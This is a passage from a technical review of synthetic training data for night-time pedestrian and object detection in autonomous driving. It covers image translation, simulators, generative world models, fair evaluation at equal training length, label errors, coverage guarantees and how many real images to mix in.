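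### Brightening the night image instead

A team can also brighten each night image on the vehicle before the detector processes it, which requires no new labels or retraining. However, George and colleagues point out that enhancement only makes existing night images more usable, whereas translation adds labelled night scenes to the training set.

CycleGAN-Turbo is too slow to enhance camera images on the vehicle. It takes 0.29 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, so it can translate 37,000 training images in three hours, but a camera that delivers 30 images a second leaves only 0.033 seconds for each. Enhancement on the vehicle needs a much smaller network or a simple formula, such as the contrast equalisation mentioned earlier, which hardly changed accuracy.

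Brightening a night image is also harder than darkening a daytime one, because the dark image has lost detail. A simple formula amplifies the noise along with the pedestrian, while a generative model fills dark areas with plausible content. Parmar and colleagues found that CycleGAN and CUT often invented artefacts when turning night into day. A developer can find and discard a bad image during training, but a detector on the road receives the invented content directly, so the car may brake for a person who isn't there or miss one whom the enhancement has smoothed away.

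*DarkDriving* sets aside 3,632 pairs of day and night images for testing, so a developer can test an enhancement method directly by comparing a brightened night image with the real daytime view. The developer could also use these pairs to test day-to-night translation pixel by pixel, though only for cars on a closed test field.

Both methods are limited to scenes that a camera has already recorded. If a dataset has no daytime images of people walking along country roads, translation can't produce night images of them, and developers have to build such scenes from scratch.

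## Building missing scenes with simulators and generative world models

Translators like those George and colleagues compared keep the original image's street and people. If the recordings contain no pedestrian crossing an unlit country road, a developer has to build that scene, choosing the road, the pedestrian's position and clothing, and the lamps that light them. *HelloWorld* (2026), which presents a generator of driving videos, points out that recordings contain only the routes the car drove and the arrangements of traffic it met. Recordings can't show what the camera would have captured if a child had stepped out from behind a parked van.

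Recordings contain especially few dangerous scenes, because drivers avoid them and crews can't stage them with real children. Developers can build these scenes with a simulator, which renders images from a three-dimensional model, or with a generative model, which has learned what streets look like from real video.

### How a simulator makes a night image

A driving simulator such as CARLA stores a street as a collection of 3D models. Each surface has a material that determines how it reflects light, and each lamp has a position, a colour and an intensity that depends on direction. A surface that faces a small lamp at distance d receives the illuminance

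E = I / d²,

where I is the lamp's intensity in that direction. Suppose a low beam sends 20,000 candela towards a pedestrian's shins but only 500 towards the chest. At 40 metres, the shins receive 12.5 lux and the chest 0.3 lux. The simulator multiplies these values by the share of light that the clothing reflects, perhaps 5% for black cloth and 80% for white. The result is a person lit only from the knees down.

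A camera model then turns the scene into an image. An object of height H at distance Z appears f × H / Z pixels high, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 2,000, a person 1.7 metres tall at 40 metres is 85 pixels high. A good camera model also adds lens glare, motion blur and sensor noise, because without them the night image is cleaner than a real one.

The labels come from the same calculation. The program projects every point on the pedestrian's surface into the image and draws the smallest box that contains them all. It also calculates how much of the pedestrian a parked car hides. The label is correct even when the pedestrian is too poorly lit for a human annotator to see.

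In a simulator, developers can vary one attribute at a time or work through a list of combinations. Four kinds of clothing, three levels of street lighting, two headlight beams and five distances give 120 images of a single crossing. Kidd and Spivey ran at most three trials per combination on their test track, whereas a simulator could repeat each combination on a hundred streets. But a simulator can vary only what someone has modelled. The reflective strips that two cars failed to handle in Kidd and Spivey's tests send light back towards its source. Ordinary simulated materials scatter light, so simulated strips look like grey cloth unless a developer adds a suitable material.

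Some developers aim for realism. Yang and colleagues, for example, used CARLA to render night images with headlight effects and different light levels. Others use domain randomisation, which varies textures, lighting and objects so widely that real images may fall within the range the detector was trained on.

Simulated labels also need checking. Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *Synth It Like KITTI*, generated data in CARLA for detecting cars with lidar. They found that some of the simulator's boxes had the wrong size and that cars built into the maps had no boxes at all. Even a correct box can differ from the human labels in the test set, because annotators draw boxes more or less tightly. Marcus and colleagues therefore shortened each simulated box by

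0.2 m + 0.25 × d,

where d is the difference between the box's length and the extent of the lidar points inside it. They made smaller corrections to width and height, and they confirm that such corrections are crucial for precise detection on real data. After training on simulated data, fine-tuning on a small amount of real data nearly matched a detector trained on the full real dataset, and fine-tuning on all of it gave slightly better results. Lidar has its own light source, so these results say little about how well simulated night photographs would work.

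### Simulated runways

One aviation study tested simulated night images directly. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), from Airbus and the aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO, trained Faster R-CNN to find runways during landing. They added 10,000 images from the commercial flight simulator X-Plane 12 to 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports. The simulated images covered 199 airports, and half showed day and half night. The team tested the detectors on 200 real day images and 200 real night images from eight other airports.

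The table shows average precision multiplied by 100, the scale that most studies in this section use.

| Training images | Real day test | Real night test |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Both | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| Both, with an alignment loss | 67.50 | 43.75 |

The simulated images nearly tripled the night score, although no detector had trained on a real night image. Adding the real daytime images to the simulated ones improved the day score by 9 points but hardly changed the night score. The alignment loss, which makes the network represent real and simulated runways similarly, added less than a point to either score.

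It is unclear how much of the improvement at night came from the simulated darkness. The simulator also supplied 180 more airports and more accurate labels, since the labels on the real images came from GPS positions and contained some errors. Chigot and colleagues trained another detector on 10,000 simulated daytime images. Its score at night would have separated these effects, but they report only its daytime score.

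All the detectors trained for 10,000 steps, with eight images per step. The detector trained on 1,000 real images therefore processed each image 80 times, while the one trained on both sets processed each about seven times. The first detector may have memorised its images, which would exaggerate the daytime benefit of simulation.

Even with simulated images, the night score was still 23 points below the day score. Runways are probably also an easier case than pedestrians, because at night they appear as regular patterns of lamps, which a flight simulator can reproduce well.

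### From a safety requirement to a set of scenes

A simulator can produce far more scenes than anyone needs, so a team has to choose which ones to build. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, a paper from Bosch and the University of Kassel, derive the choice from safety requirements. They first describe the operational design domain by variables such as time of day, weather and distance to the pedestrian. They then generate a test set that covers combinations of these values, using larger combinations only where the situation is critical for safety. The detector passes in condition o if

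P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α,

where s is its performance, τ the required level and α the accepted probability of being wrong.

A detector can fail this test because it performs poorly or because the test set is too small. Suppose the test requires a 95% probability that recall is at least 90%, and the detector finds 46 of 50 pedestrians on unlit crossings. If all values of recall were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true recall reaches 90% is about 59%. Moustafa and colleagues would call this a data gap, since there are too few test images for a reliable answer. If the detector found 35 of the 50, the probability would be below 0.1%, and they would call it a confirmed performance gap.

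For confirmed gaps, the team generates training images with the missing content, mixes them with real ones, retrains the detector and tests it again. The team can also revise the requirements if the results reveal a condition that nobody had listed. Moustafa and colleagues suggest combining this procedure with active learning, because a detector's uncertainty alone does not show which failures are dangerous.

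The paper describes a concept and reports no experiments. A vision system may fail on a simulated test image because of the simulation rather than the missing condition. A team should therefore confirm the most important gaps with at least a few real images before generating thousands of training images.

### Generating an image from boxes and a road map

Building detailed 3D streets by hand is expensive, so developers also use diffusion models that generate an image from a simple layout: a road map and a 3D box for each vehicle and person. Software projects the lane lines and boxes into the camera's view, and the model fills in everything else.

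The generator learns from real videos for which these layouts are known. At each training step, the software adds noise ε to the compressed video, and the network has to predict the noise from the noisy version z_t, the noise level t and the conditions c. Its loss is

|ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)|²,

where c contains the layout and usually a text description. Using the layout helps the network to predict the noise, so it learns to place cars and people where the boxes are. After training, a developer can move a box or change the text and generate a scene that no camera recorded.

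| Method | What the developer sets | What the software invents | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Objects, materials, lamps and camera | Only what the developer leaves to chance | The 3D scene |
| Generator with a layout | Boxes, road map and a description | Clothing, buildings, lamps and shadows | The layout |
| 3D model inserted into a real video | The object and its path | Shadows, reflections and transitions | Existing labels plus the new object's box |
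| Generator with text only | A description | Almost everything | People or another model, afterwards |

In a layout-based generator, the word "night" in the description does not set the illuminance or the headlight beam. *Drive&Gen* (2025), which uses generated video to test and train driving software, notes that other methods at the time could not control the sun's angle or set the time of day to the minute. Those methods were therefore poorly suited to a requirement such as "sun 3° below the horizon, low beams on".

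The labels are correct only if the generator draws what the layout specifies. A common check is to take a detector trained on real images and run it on a generated copy of a labelled dataset. In one such check, described in the study of Dream4Drive discussed below, mean average precision was 36.1 on real images and 24.4 on generated ones, or 68% of the real-image score. The study reports a relative performance of 82%, but that figure is for a broader score.

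*DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by fitting the label after the object is drawn. One model proposes a place for the new object, an image editor draws it, and another model finds where it ended up. The software then adjusts the 3D box to match.

Simulators and generators can also work together. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) reconstructs recorded scenes in a simulator and uses the simulator's output to guide an image generator. The study tested whether the generated images could replace real ones from a particular area. The table shows two detectors' mean average precision in that area.

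| Training images | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from elsewhere | 39.98 | 50.59 |
| Generated only, including the target area | 45.50 | 49.07 |
| Real from elsewhere and generated | 51.02 | 55.79 |
| Real, from the target area | 48.83 | 55.23 |

The combination slightly outperformed real images from the target area for both detectors. Generated images alone were better than real images from elsewhere for DETR3D but worse for PETR, so those real images were still useful. Generated images of the target area were also needed, because DETR3D scored only 29.39 without them.

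### Nvidia's Cosmos and other industrial systems

A world model predicts how a scene develops over time, so it can generate a video instead of a single image. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu et al., 2025) describes how Nvidia adapted its general video model, Cosmos, to driving. Nvidia first trained the model further on about 20,000 hours of its own recordings, then used 750 hours of recordings with maps and boxes to teach it to follow layouts.

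To generate new clips, the software projects the map and boxes of a real scene into the camera's view. A language model rewrites the scene's description for night, morning, late-afternoon sun, rain, snow, fog or clear weather, without changing the objects. Cosmos generates a front-camera video, which a second model can extend to as many as six cameras. A vision-language model then checks the clips for visible faults, such as objects that disappear. In Nvidia's experiments, it discarded 3% of the clips.

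In this procedure, a night clip has the same cars and pedestrians as its source, so it is close to a translation. To create a new scene, a developer has to change the boxes, the map or the camera's path. Another Nvidia model can estimate maps and boxes from unlabelled video, which provides more layouts, but any pedestrian it misses will also be missing from the layout.

Nvidia reports that the generated clips helped a detector find lane markings in the Waymo Open Dataset. With one generated clip for each real one, the detector's F1 score rose from 0.428 to 0.451 overall and from 0.402 to 0.455 at night. Training ran for 24 epochs, or passes through the data, with or without generated clips, so adding them at this ratio probably doubled the number of training steps.

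In the study's control, adding the same proportion of clips altered by simple filters for rain, fog and darkness gave a night score of only 0.405. The additional steps alone are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement from Cosmos. However, the validation set had only 144 clips, and only some of them showed night.

The benefit shrank as the amount of real data grew. In fog, on Nvidia's own recordings, it fell from 9.4% with 2,000 real clips to 2.4% with 20,000. Nvidia attributes the decline to saturation and expects more varied generated clips to help further. Still, a team with plenty of real data should expect a smaller benefit from generated clips than a team with little.

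Other companies describe similar systems, mostly with less evidence about detection. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) presents generated videos of tigers and horses on the road, and of rain, snow and fog. It reports an FID of 7.04 on nuScenes. In *Scenario Coverage*, a post from Nuro, Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh (2026) show a scene that the company generated from a written description to fill a gap in coverage. Neither example shows that a detector improved. Zeng and Dong (2026) warn in their survey, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, that more realistic images do not necessarily make driving safer.

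*InstaDrive* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on its generated version of the nuScenes training set reached a mean average precision of 35.5, nearly 93% of the score with real images. Combining generated and real images raised the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which also counts errors in position, size, direction and speed, by 3.6 points to 51.9. An increase like this could come from the new images or from longer training, and many studies have not separated the two effects.

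### Dream4Drive and the comparison at equal training length

In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Peking University and Xiaomi's car division point out that earlier studies usually trained a detector on generated images first and then on real ones. Those studies compared it with a detector trained only on the real images, for half as many epochs in total.

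Zeng and colleagues trained the real-only detector for twice as long. They also tested their own method, Dream4Drive, which adds 420 generated samples to the 28,130 real ones in nuScenes.

| Training images | Length | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | Normal | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Real and Dream4Drive | Normal | 36.1 | 47.8 |
| Real only | Double | 38.4 | 50.4 |
| Real and MagicDrive | Double | 35.4 | 39.8 |
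| Real and DriveDreamer | Double | 35.8 | 39.5 |
| Real and WoVoGen (cars, trucks and buses only) | Double | 36.2 | 18.1 |
| Real and Panacea | Double | 37.1 | 49.2 |
| Real and SubjectDrive | Double | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| Real and Dream4Drive | Double | 38.7 | 50.6 |

All five earlier methods had higher mean average precision than the detector trained only on real data for the normal length, but lower than the same detector trained for twice as long. Their apparent advantage could therefore have come from the additional training.

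MagicDrive, DriveDreamer and WoVoGen are harder to compare with the real-only detector at normal length. Their mean average precision is higher but their NDS is much lower, which suggests that their results came from different detectors or test procedures. The evidence is stronger for Panacea and SubjectDrive, whose scores follow the same pattern as the real-only results.

Unlike these methods, Dream4Drive adds objects to a scene instead of regenerating the existing layout. It starts with a real video and calculates the depth, surface directions and edges of the background. It then places a 3D model of a new object in the scene, and a generator produces the final video with matching shadows and reflections. To make the 420 samples, Zeng and colleagues inserted one object from each of ten classes into seven scenes and kept six frames from each of the 70 videos. This took under three hours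 of computing and about five minutes of human work.

The gain of 0.3 points at double length is small, given that results differed by up to 0.2 points when Zeng and colleagues later repeated a higher-resolution experiment with other randomly chosen scenes. The gains were larger at that resolution, where the study also tested simply pasting the 3D model into the image.

| Length of training | Real only | With pasted objects | With Dream4Drive |
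|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

Dream4Drive's advantage over real data fell from 4.6 to 1.4 points when training length doubled, and stayed at 1.4 when it tripled. At normal length, simply pasting in objects did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from having added objects rather than from making them realistic. At triple length, pasting gave no benefit, while realistic shadows and reflections still seemed to help. The advantage at normal length may be slightly overstated, because the published scores for the ten classes average 40.1, not the reported 40.7.

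With training of normal length, using 14 scenes instead of seven lowered the score from 40.7 to 40.4, and using 35 lowered it to 39.7. Zeng and colleagues suspect that too many unusual scenes dilute the ordinary ones. Adding 420 versions in other conditions, such as rain or night, improved the score by 0.3 to 0.6 points, depending on the length of training. This suggests that new conditions may help more than additional scenes of the same kind, although Zeng and colleagues report no separate score for real night images.

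Yao and colleagues also found that repeating existing layouts was inefficient. They used an agent based on GPT-6 to add objects and weather that targeted a detector's current weaknesses. The resulting detector scored 45.98, 4.09 points more than with replayed layouts, using about half as many generated frames. However, in each round they chose their targets from the 75 worst of the 150 validation scenes, then measured the result on all 150. The agent edited only training scenes, so no validation images were used for training, but the generated data was tailored to the detector's weaknesses on the same scenes used to test it. The gain would probably be smaller on a separate test set.

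### What a fair comparison requires

The amount of training is roughly

images processed = epochs × (real images + generated images).

Adding 28,130 generated images to the 28,130 real ones doubles the amount of training if the number of epochs stays the same. Keeping the amount of training fixed instead halves the number of times the detector processes each real image, which can put the mixed dataset at a disadvantage. The best solution is to train the detector on each dataset for several different lengths, as Zeng and colleagues did, and compare the best result from each on images that weren't used to choose the length.

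The detector, image resolution and test set must also be the same, and repeated runs are needed to show how much the score varies by chance. A third version with pasted objects or simple image filters can show whether the generator improves on these simpler methods.

The test images should be real. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) trained detectors on different mixtures of real and simulated data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness. On a validation set that was 47.1% simulated, balanced mixtures performed best. On two entirely real test sets, performance rose with the share of real training data. A team that used only the mixed validation set would therefore have chosen a mixture that performed worse on real data.

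### Gains that an average can hide

A rare condition has little effect on an average, so even a fair comparison of overall scores can fail to show that generated images improved detection in that condition. If 1% of test pedestrians are on unlit crossings, a gain of 10 percentage points in recall there adds only 0.1 points to overall recall, which can easily be smaller than the variation between training runs.

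Ren and colleagues measured the effect of generated clips on software that predicts a car's path. They added clips of pedestrians, cyclists and sharp left turns, equal to 2% of the number of real clips. In scenes with pedestrians and cyclists, the average distance between the predicted and actual paths fell from 0.774 to 0.692. Across all scenes it rose slightly, from 0.920 to 0.923, so a team that looked only at the overall score would have discarded the clips.

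*M4World* (2026) reports a similar result for trucks carrying trees. Generated clips improved recall for these trucks, while performance on the regular test set stayed about the same. The generator first needed a few real clips of such trucks, so this approach would not work for an object that nobody had recorded.

An average can also hide losses in individual classes. At triple the training length, Dream4Drive raised the score for buses from 36.7 to 40.8 and for pedestrians from 48.8 to 50.1, but lowered it for bicycles from 45.4 to 43.9. Per-class scores don't separate conditions either, so the higher pedestrian score could come entirely from daytime images. *FrozenDrive* (2026) therefore divides nuScenes into night, rain and ordinary conditions. It reports that its generated images led to better detection and lower planning errors at night than images from the other generators it tested.

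## How generated training images can mislead a model

Adding generated images to the training data can make a detector worse. Li and colleagues tested ten earlier day-to-night translators. With five of them, the detector scored lower on real night images than one trained only on real daytime images. The causes include incorrect labels, impossible lighting and a lack of variety, and many of these faults are hard to spot in a single image.

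### Boxes without people and people without boxes

Suppose a team translates 30,000 daytime images, each with three labelled pedestrians, and the translator erases 4% of the pedestrians. The inherited labels then include 3,600 boxes around empty road or wall. If the translator also shifts another 1% out of their boxes, each of these 900 pedestrians causes two errors, an empty box and a pedestrian without a box. If it also invents one pedestrian in every twentieth image, that adds 1,500 more pedestrians without boxes.

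An average loss rate can hide errors that are concentrated in one group. If 30% of the pedestrians are distant, and the translator erases 11% of these but only 1% of the others, the overall rate is 4%. But distant pedestrians, who are already the hardest to detect, account for more than four-fifths of the empty boxes.

The harm depends on how consistent the errors are. With the usual classification loss, a network's score for an object tends towards the share of similar-looking examples that are labelled. If 4% of visible pedestrians have no box, the score for a pedestrian tends towards 0.96, which does little damage. But if an image translator adds 15,000 unlabelled spots that look like traffic lights to a dataset with 10,000 labelled traffic lights, the score tends towards 10,000 / 25,000 = 0.40. A detector that reports only scores above 0.5 would then miss most traffic lights.

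This may be why all ten translators made traffic lights harder to detect. The three that used the labelled boxes to protect objects during translation had the best overall scores. Even with these three, average precision for traffic lights fell from 0.083 to between 0.044 and 0.063, because they could still add lights to the background.

### Filtering and sampling

An obvious check is to run a second detector on the translated images and compare its detections with the boxes inherited from the originals. If this detector confirms 80% of the boxes that still contain a pedestrian and 2% of those left empty by translation, then with 86,400 correct boxes and 3,600 empty ones, it fails to confirm 17,280 correct boxes and 3,528 empty ones, so only 17% of the unconfirmed boxes are wrong.

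Deleting all the unconfirmed boxes would make the dataset worse, because 17,280 people would remain in the images without labels. Deleting the images that contain these boxes would remove many of the faint pedestrians the team wanted to add. A better option is to exclude the doubtful areas from the loss, so that the detector learns nothing from them, or to have a person check them.

The second detector and the one the team wants to improve should also have different training data, or both may miss the same objects. George and colleagues trained the detector in their object-preserving loss on a subset of EuroCity Persons that they did not use to train or test the final detectors.

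A detector designed to find whole cars can miss a single false headlight, so invented objects need a finer check. The segmentation network that Li and colleagues use to train their image translator could also filter the finished images. It would flag any pixel outside the labelled objects where an object class is more probable than background.

A person can measure the error rate by comparing randomly chosen boxes in the day and night versions. If 16 of 400 boxes are empty in the night version, the loss rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 6%. Distant pedestrians need a separate sample.

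In 2024, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 29 AI practitioners and responsible-AI experts for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025). Most validation of generated data was "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". The practitioners worked mainly with text, but the same habit would be risky with images. If 1% of the bounding boxes are empty, someone who checks 20 images with 60 boxes in total has a 55% chance of finding no empty box.

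### Light that does not fit the scene

Sunlit pavement may receive five times as much light as the shade beside it. If a model that converts day images to night darkens both equally, a pedestrian's sun shadow remains in the night image. A shadow at someone's feet is a useful sign of a person by day, and a detector trained on these images learns to use it at night too.

Headlights cause the opposite problem, because the translator has to add light that the daytime image doesn't contain. If it adds none, the generated images, like simply darkened ones, will include no people lit only from the knees down.

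Generated images can also be too smooth. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, describes a method called PASTA. Its developers found that synthetic images vary less than real ones in fine detail, which they attributed to simpler textures. Missing sensor noise would have a similar effect. Randomly altering the fine detail of the synthetic training images significantly improved detection on real ones.

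Brightness statistics can reveal some of these faults. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, studied CIFAKE, a dataset that pairs 60,000 small photographs in ten classes with 60,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained three networks on the generated images and tested them on 10,000 real ones. For each class, they also measured the entropy of the brightness,

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ,

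where pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, and one that uses 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8.

The classes whose generated images differed most in entropy from the real ones tended to lose the most F1. On one brightness scale, the correlation was between 0.65 and 0.87 for the three networks. With only ten classes, one extreme class can strongly influence the correlation, and the generated frogs were far worse than the rest.

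A team can compare translated night images with real ones by measuring entropy, the noise in evenly coloured areas, and how brightness changes from the near road to the far road. Missing noise is easy to add afterwards, but correcting shadows and headlights requires knowing the shape of the scene. The translation studies score whole images, so they do not show how much each physical error harms performance.

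### A generator with the same gap

A generator is likely to be weakest in the conditions that its own training data lacks. BDD100K is a popular source of night images, but Becker and colleagues count only 67 images of foggy nights among its 69,863 labelled training images, and 7 in its validation set. A model trained on BDD100K to translate images into foggy night scenes would have to learn from those 67 images, which may come from only a few drives, and there would be only 7 to check its results against.

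General image editors don't reliably solve the problem. Hashemi and colleagues needed night images for testing and found that written prompts performed very poorly. They instead fine-tuned CycleGAN-Turbo on real day and night images from the same dataset, which is possible only if the dataset already contains some images of the scarce condition.

Automatic tagging is also unreliable for such conditions. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) tested vision-language models on 800 frames from northern Europe, 100 for each combination of weather and time of day. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, recognised light fog in 56% of the daytime frames but only 9% of the night frames. It therefore could not be relied on to find more foggy nights in an archive or to confirm that a generated image shows one.

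### What coverage guarantees

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) examine mathematically what happens when generated data does or does not cover the real world in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*. They consider a classifier with two possible answers, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Real images follow a distribution P, and generated images follow a distribution Q. They assume that an image has the same probability of each label under both distributions.

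Generated data covers the real distribution if every set of images with a positive probability under P also has one under Q. Suppose the ratio of the two densities, p(x)/q(x), also has an upper limit. Then, with high probability, training on n generated images gives a real-world error that exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times

√(ε + C/√n),

where ε reflects how well the chosen type of network can represent the correct answer, and C depends on the network and the required confidence. The error falls at the same rate as it would with real training images, but the constant can be larger. If foggy nights make up 1% of operation and 0.1% of the generated images, for example, the ratio reaches at least 10. A weaker limit on the ratio still gives a guarantee, but with a slower rate.

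The guarantee does not cover kinds of images that the generator never produces. Suppose these make up 2% of real images. A sufficiently flexible network can then be almost perfect on generated images and wrong on nearly all of that 2%. More generated data does not fix this, and testing on generated data does not reveal it, because a network that fails on the 2% gives the same answers on generated images as one that handles them correctly.

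Generated images can mislead a model even when their distribution looks very similar to that of the real images. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance one would have to move the images of one distribution to turn it into the other. It can be arbitrarily small even if the two distributions have no images in common. A low distance score, including a low FID, therefore doesn't prove that the generated images cover the real distribution.

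A guarantee returns if neither the network's output nor the correct answer can change abruptly. Let f(x) be the network's output for image x, positive for "pedestrian" and negative otherwise, and let f*(x) be the corresponding correct value. If they change by at most L and L* per unit of distance between images, a correctly classified generated image x protects all images within the radius

r(x) = min(|f(x)| / L, |f*(x)| / L*).

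With f(x) = 4, L = 2, f*(x) = 3 and L* = 1, the radius is 2. Neither f nor f* can change sign within that distance, so the network's answer stays correct. The excess error in operation is at most the probability that a real image lies outside all of these protected neighbourhoods. For large vision networks, the known bounds on L are usually too loose to give a useful radius.

Odunlami and colleagues tested whether real generators leave such gaps by having four of them recreate photographs of bears and big cats from captions, which produced 32,200 images. A classifier could distinguish the real images from the generated ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the two distributions hardly overlap. They then trained networks on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. In the extreme case, the error was at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real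 ones.

Nobody would train a detector this way, and ordinary training gave much better results. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks of different designs on generated images alone. Networks that made fewer errors on generated images also tended to make fewer on real ones, with r² up to 0.92 for one generator. The researchers still recommend validating on real images because the theory cannot explain why ordinary networks do so well.

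Mixing in real images also restores coverage. If a share λ of the training data is a random sample from operation, the mixed density is at least λ × p(x), so the ratio of p(x) to the mixed density can't exceed 1/λ. With 10% real images, the limit is 10. The sample must include the missing condition, because real daytime images don't cover foggy nights. This limit also doesn't protect against wrong labels, such as those for pedestrians the generator has erased.

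### Daytime streets in the dark

Even a perfect day-to-night image translator keeps the crowds, open shops and summer clothes of the original afternoon photo. Reflective strips appear in the night image only if someone was wearing them in the original.

Making several versions of each image adds little. If a team makes ten night versions of each of 30,000 images, with a correlation of 0.8 between versions, the formula used earlier for repeated sightings in test sets makes the 300,000 images equivalent to about 36,600 independent ones. The formula is only a rough guide for training data, but it shows why the number of source scenes is a better measure of the size of a training set than the number of images.

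A team can use the labels alone to check whether translated night images match real ones, by comparing the number of pedestrians per image, their distances and their positions. If the real images average one pedestrian and the translated images average three, the team can choose quieter daytime scenes as sources. This should also reduce the number of people the translator erases. For clothing and behaviour that occur only at night, the team needs real recordings or newly built scenes.

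### Learning the generator's traces

If generated images contain traces that let a classifier tell them from real ones, a detector can use those traces as a shortcut. Suppose a generator inserted every pedestrian in a training set into a real background. The detector can lower its loss by responding to traces of the insertion, which real pedestrians don't have.

Mixing real and generated images unevenly across classes can harm a model, as an experiment by Paxton and colleagues shows. Networks trained on the CIFAKE images hardly recognised real frogs, so the researchers replaced the generated frogs with real photographs and left the other nine classes generated. Recall for frogs rose by 0.66 to 0.92, depending on the network, but precision for frogs fell by 0.42 to 0.69, and recall fell for every other class.

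The published scores imply that one network, MobileNetV2, had a final precision of about 0.19 for frogs, meaning that about four in five of the images it labelled as frogs showed something else. Paxton and colleagues attribute this to a disturbed balance in learning. The network had probably learned to associate the look of a real photograph with frogs, because frogs were the only class with real photographs.

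To keep the model from using the generator's traces as a clue, every class and condition should include both real and generated examples where possible, and some images without pedestrians should pass through the same generator. The team can check for this problem by running real images of empty streets through the generator and seeing whether the detector's false alarms increase.

Training on generated night images can also reduce a detector's daytime performance, particularly if the last training steps include no daytime images. George and colleagues tested their fine-tuned detectors only at night, so the effect on daytime performance is unknown. A team should keep real daytime images in the training data and repeat the daytime test after each change.

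### How many real images to mix in

When Paxton and colleagues instead mixed real images evenly into all ten classes, the F1 score for frogs improved substantially with only 10% real images. With 30% to 40%, they saw no significant difference from training on real images alone.

The order of training mattered too. The researchers fine-tuned networks already trained on generated images, using 10% of the real images. MobileNetV2's F1 score for frogs rose from 0.12 to 0.67 after 10 epochs and 0.74 after 150, but training on all the real images gave 0.86. The gap was smaller for a vision transformer, another type of network, which scored 0.93 after fine-tuning and 0.96 when trained on all the real images.

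The figure of 30% to 40% applies to images from one old generator. Networks trained on images from a second generator, EDM, did almost as well as networks trained on real images, so EDM images would need fewer real ones mixed in. Paxton and colleagues don't report training on the 30% of real images alone. Classifying small photographs into ten classes is easy for networks pretrained on a large collection, so those real images might have been nearly enough by themselves.

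For pedestrian detection at night, George and colleagues varied how many real images they mixed with the translated ones. The table shows Pedestron's miss rate, which was 20% before fine-tuning and 14% after fine-tuning with all 4,000 real night images.

| Real night images added | Contrastive-SDXL | CycleGAN-Turbo | InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 21% | 37% |
| 213 | 15% | 18% | 25% |
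| 427 | 15% | 17% | 20% |
| 853 | 14% | 16% | 19% |

The first 213 real images removed more than half of the harm done by InstructPix2Pix, but returning to the original miss rate took 427. The 853 real images made up about 17% of the mixture, well below the 30% to 40% in the CIFAKE study.

Hofmeijer and colleagues also conclude that a small amount of real data can greatly improve a detector trained on synthetic images, and they call the reason an open question. The real images may correct shortcuts. They cite evidence that detectors trained on synthetic images differ from those trained on real images mainly in their later layers, which a few real images might be enough to adjust. But in the CIFAKE study, the differences between networks trained on real images and those trained on the Stable Diffusion images began in the first layers, which may be why fine-tuning on so few real images was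 not enough.

No single ratio of generated to real images suits every generator. A team should train with several ratios, including one with no generated images, and choose the ratio whose model performs best on real images of the missing condition. It should then limit the generated share within each condition, because a 50% limit for the whole dataset would still allow every night image to be generated.

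### Generators trained on generated images

A company that archives generated clips may later train its next generator on them. Odunlami and colleagues, citing Shumailov and colleagues (2024), note that repeating this can erase the rare parts of the original data.

Chance alone can cause the loss, even if every generator reproduces the proportions in its training data without bias. If one real image in 1,000 shows a foggy night, a first training set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, as calculated earlier, in which case the generator can't learn the condition. If each later generator trains only on 1,000 images from the previous one, the chance that foggy nights have disappeared is 73% by the fifth set and 84% by the tenth.

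In practice, generators may also produce too few images of rare conditions. In the table, the share of foggy nights in each generator's output is assumed to be 90% of the share in its training data, with no random variation. The first training set contains only real images.

| Rule for each new training set | Original share of foggy nights left in the tenth set | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only images from the latest generator | 39% | None |
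| All earlier images plus an equal-sized new batch each time | 82% | Falls ever more slowly |
| 10% real images, the rest from the latest generator | 60% | 53% |
| 30% real images, the rest from the latest generator | 81% | 81% |

Repeatedly training an image generator on generated images is dangerous when each round replaces all the earlier data. Keeping the old images slows the loss of variety, and including a fixed share of real images in each round stops it at a level that depends on that share. To preserve a condition such as foggy nights, the real images must include it. An image translator that trains once on real photographs is not part of this loop, unless its pretrained model learned from generated images.

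### Records of where images came from

These rules work only if the team knows which images are real. For each generated image, it should record the source image, the generator and its version, the generator's training data, the prompt or settings, where the labels came from and the checks the image passed. If someone later finds that one version of a translator erased cyclists, the team can remove every image that version made.

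The records also prevent a testing error that is easy to miss. If a daytime image is in the test set, its night translation must stay out of the training set, because both show the same people and street. Coverage counts should also list real and generated images separately, so that 5,000 generated images of foggy nights don't hide that there are only 67 real ones.

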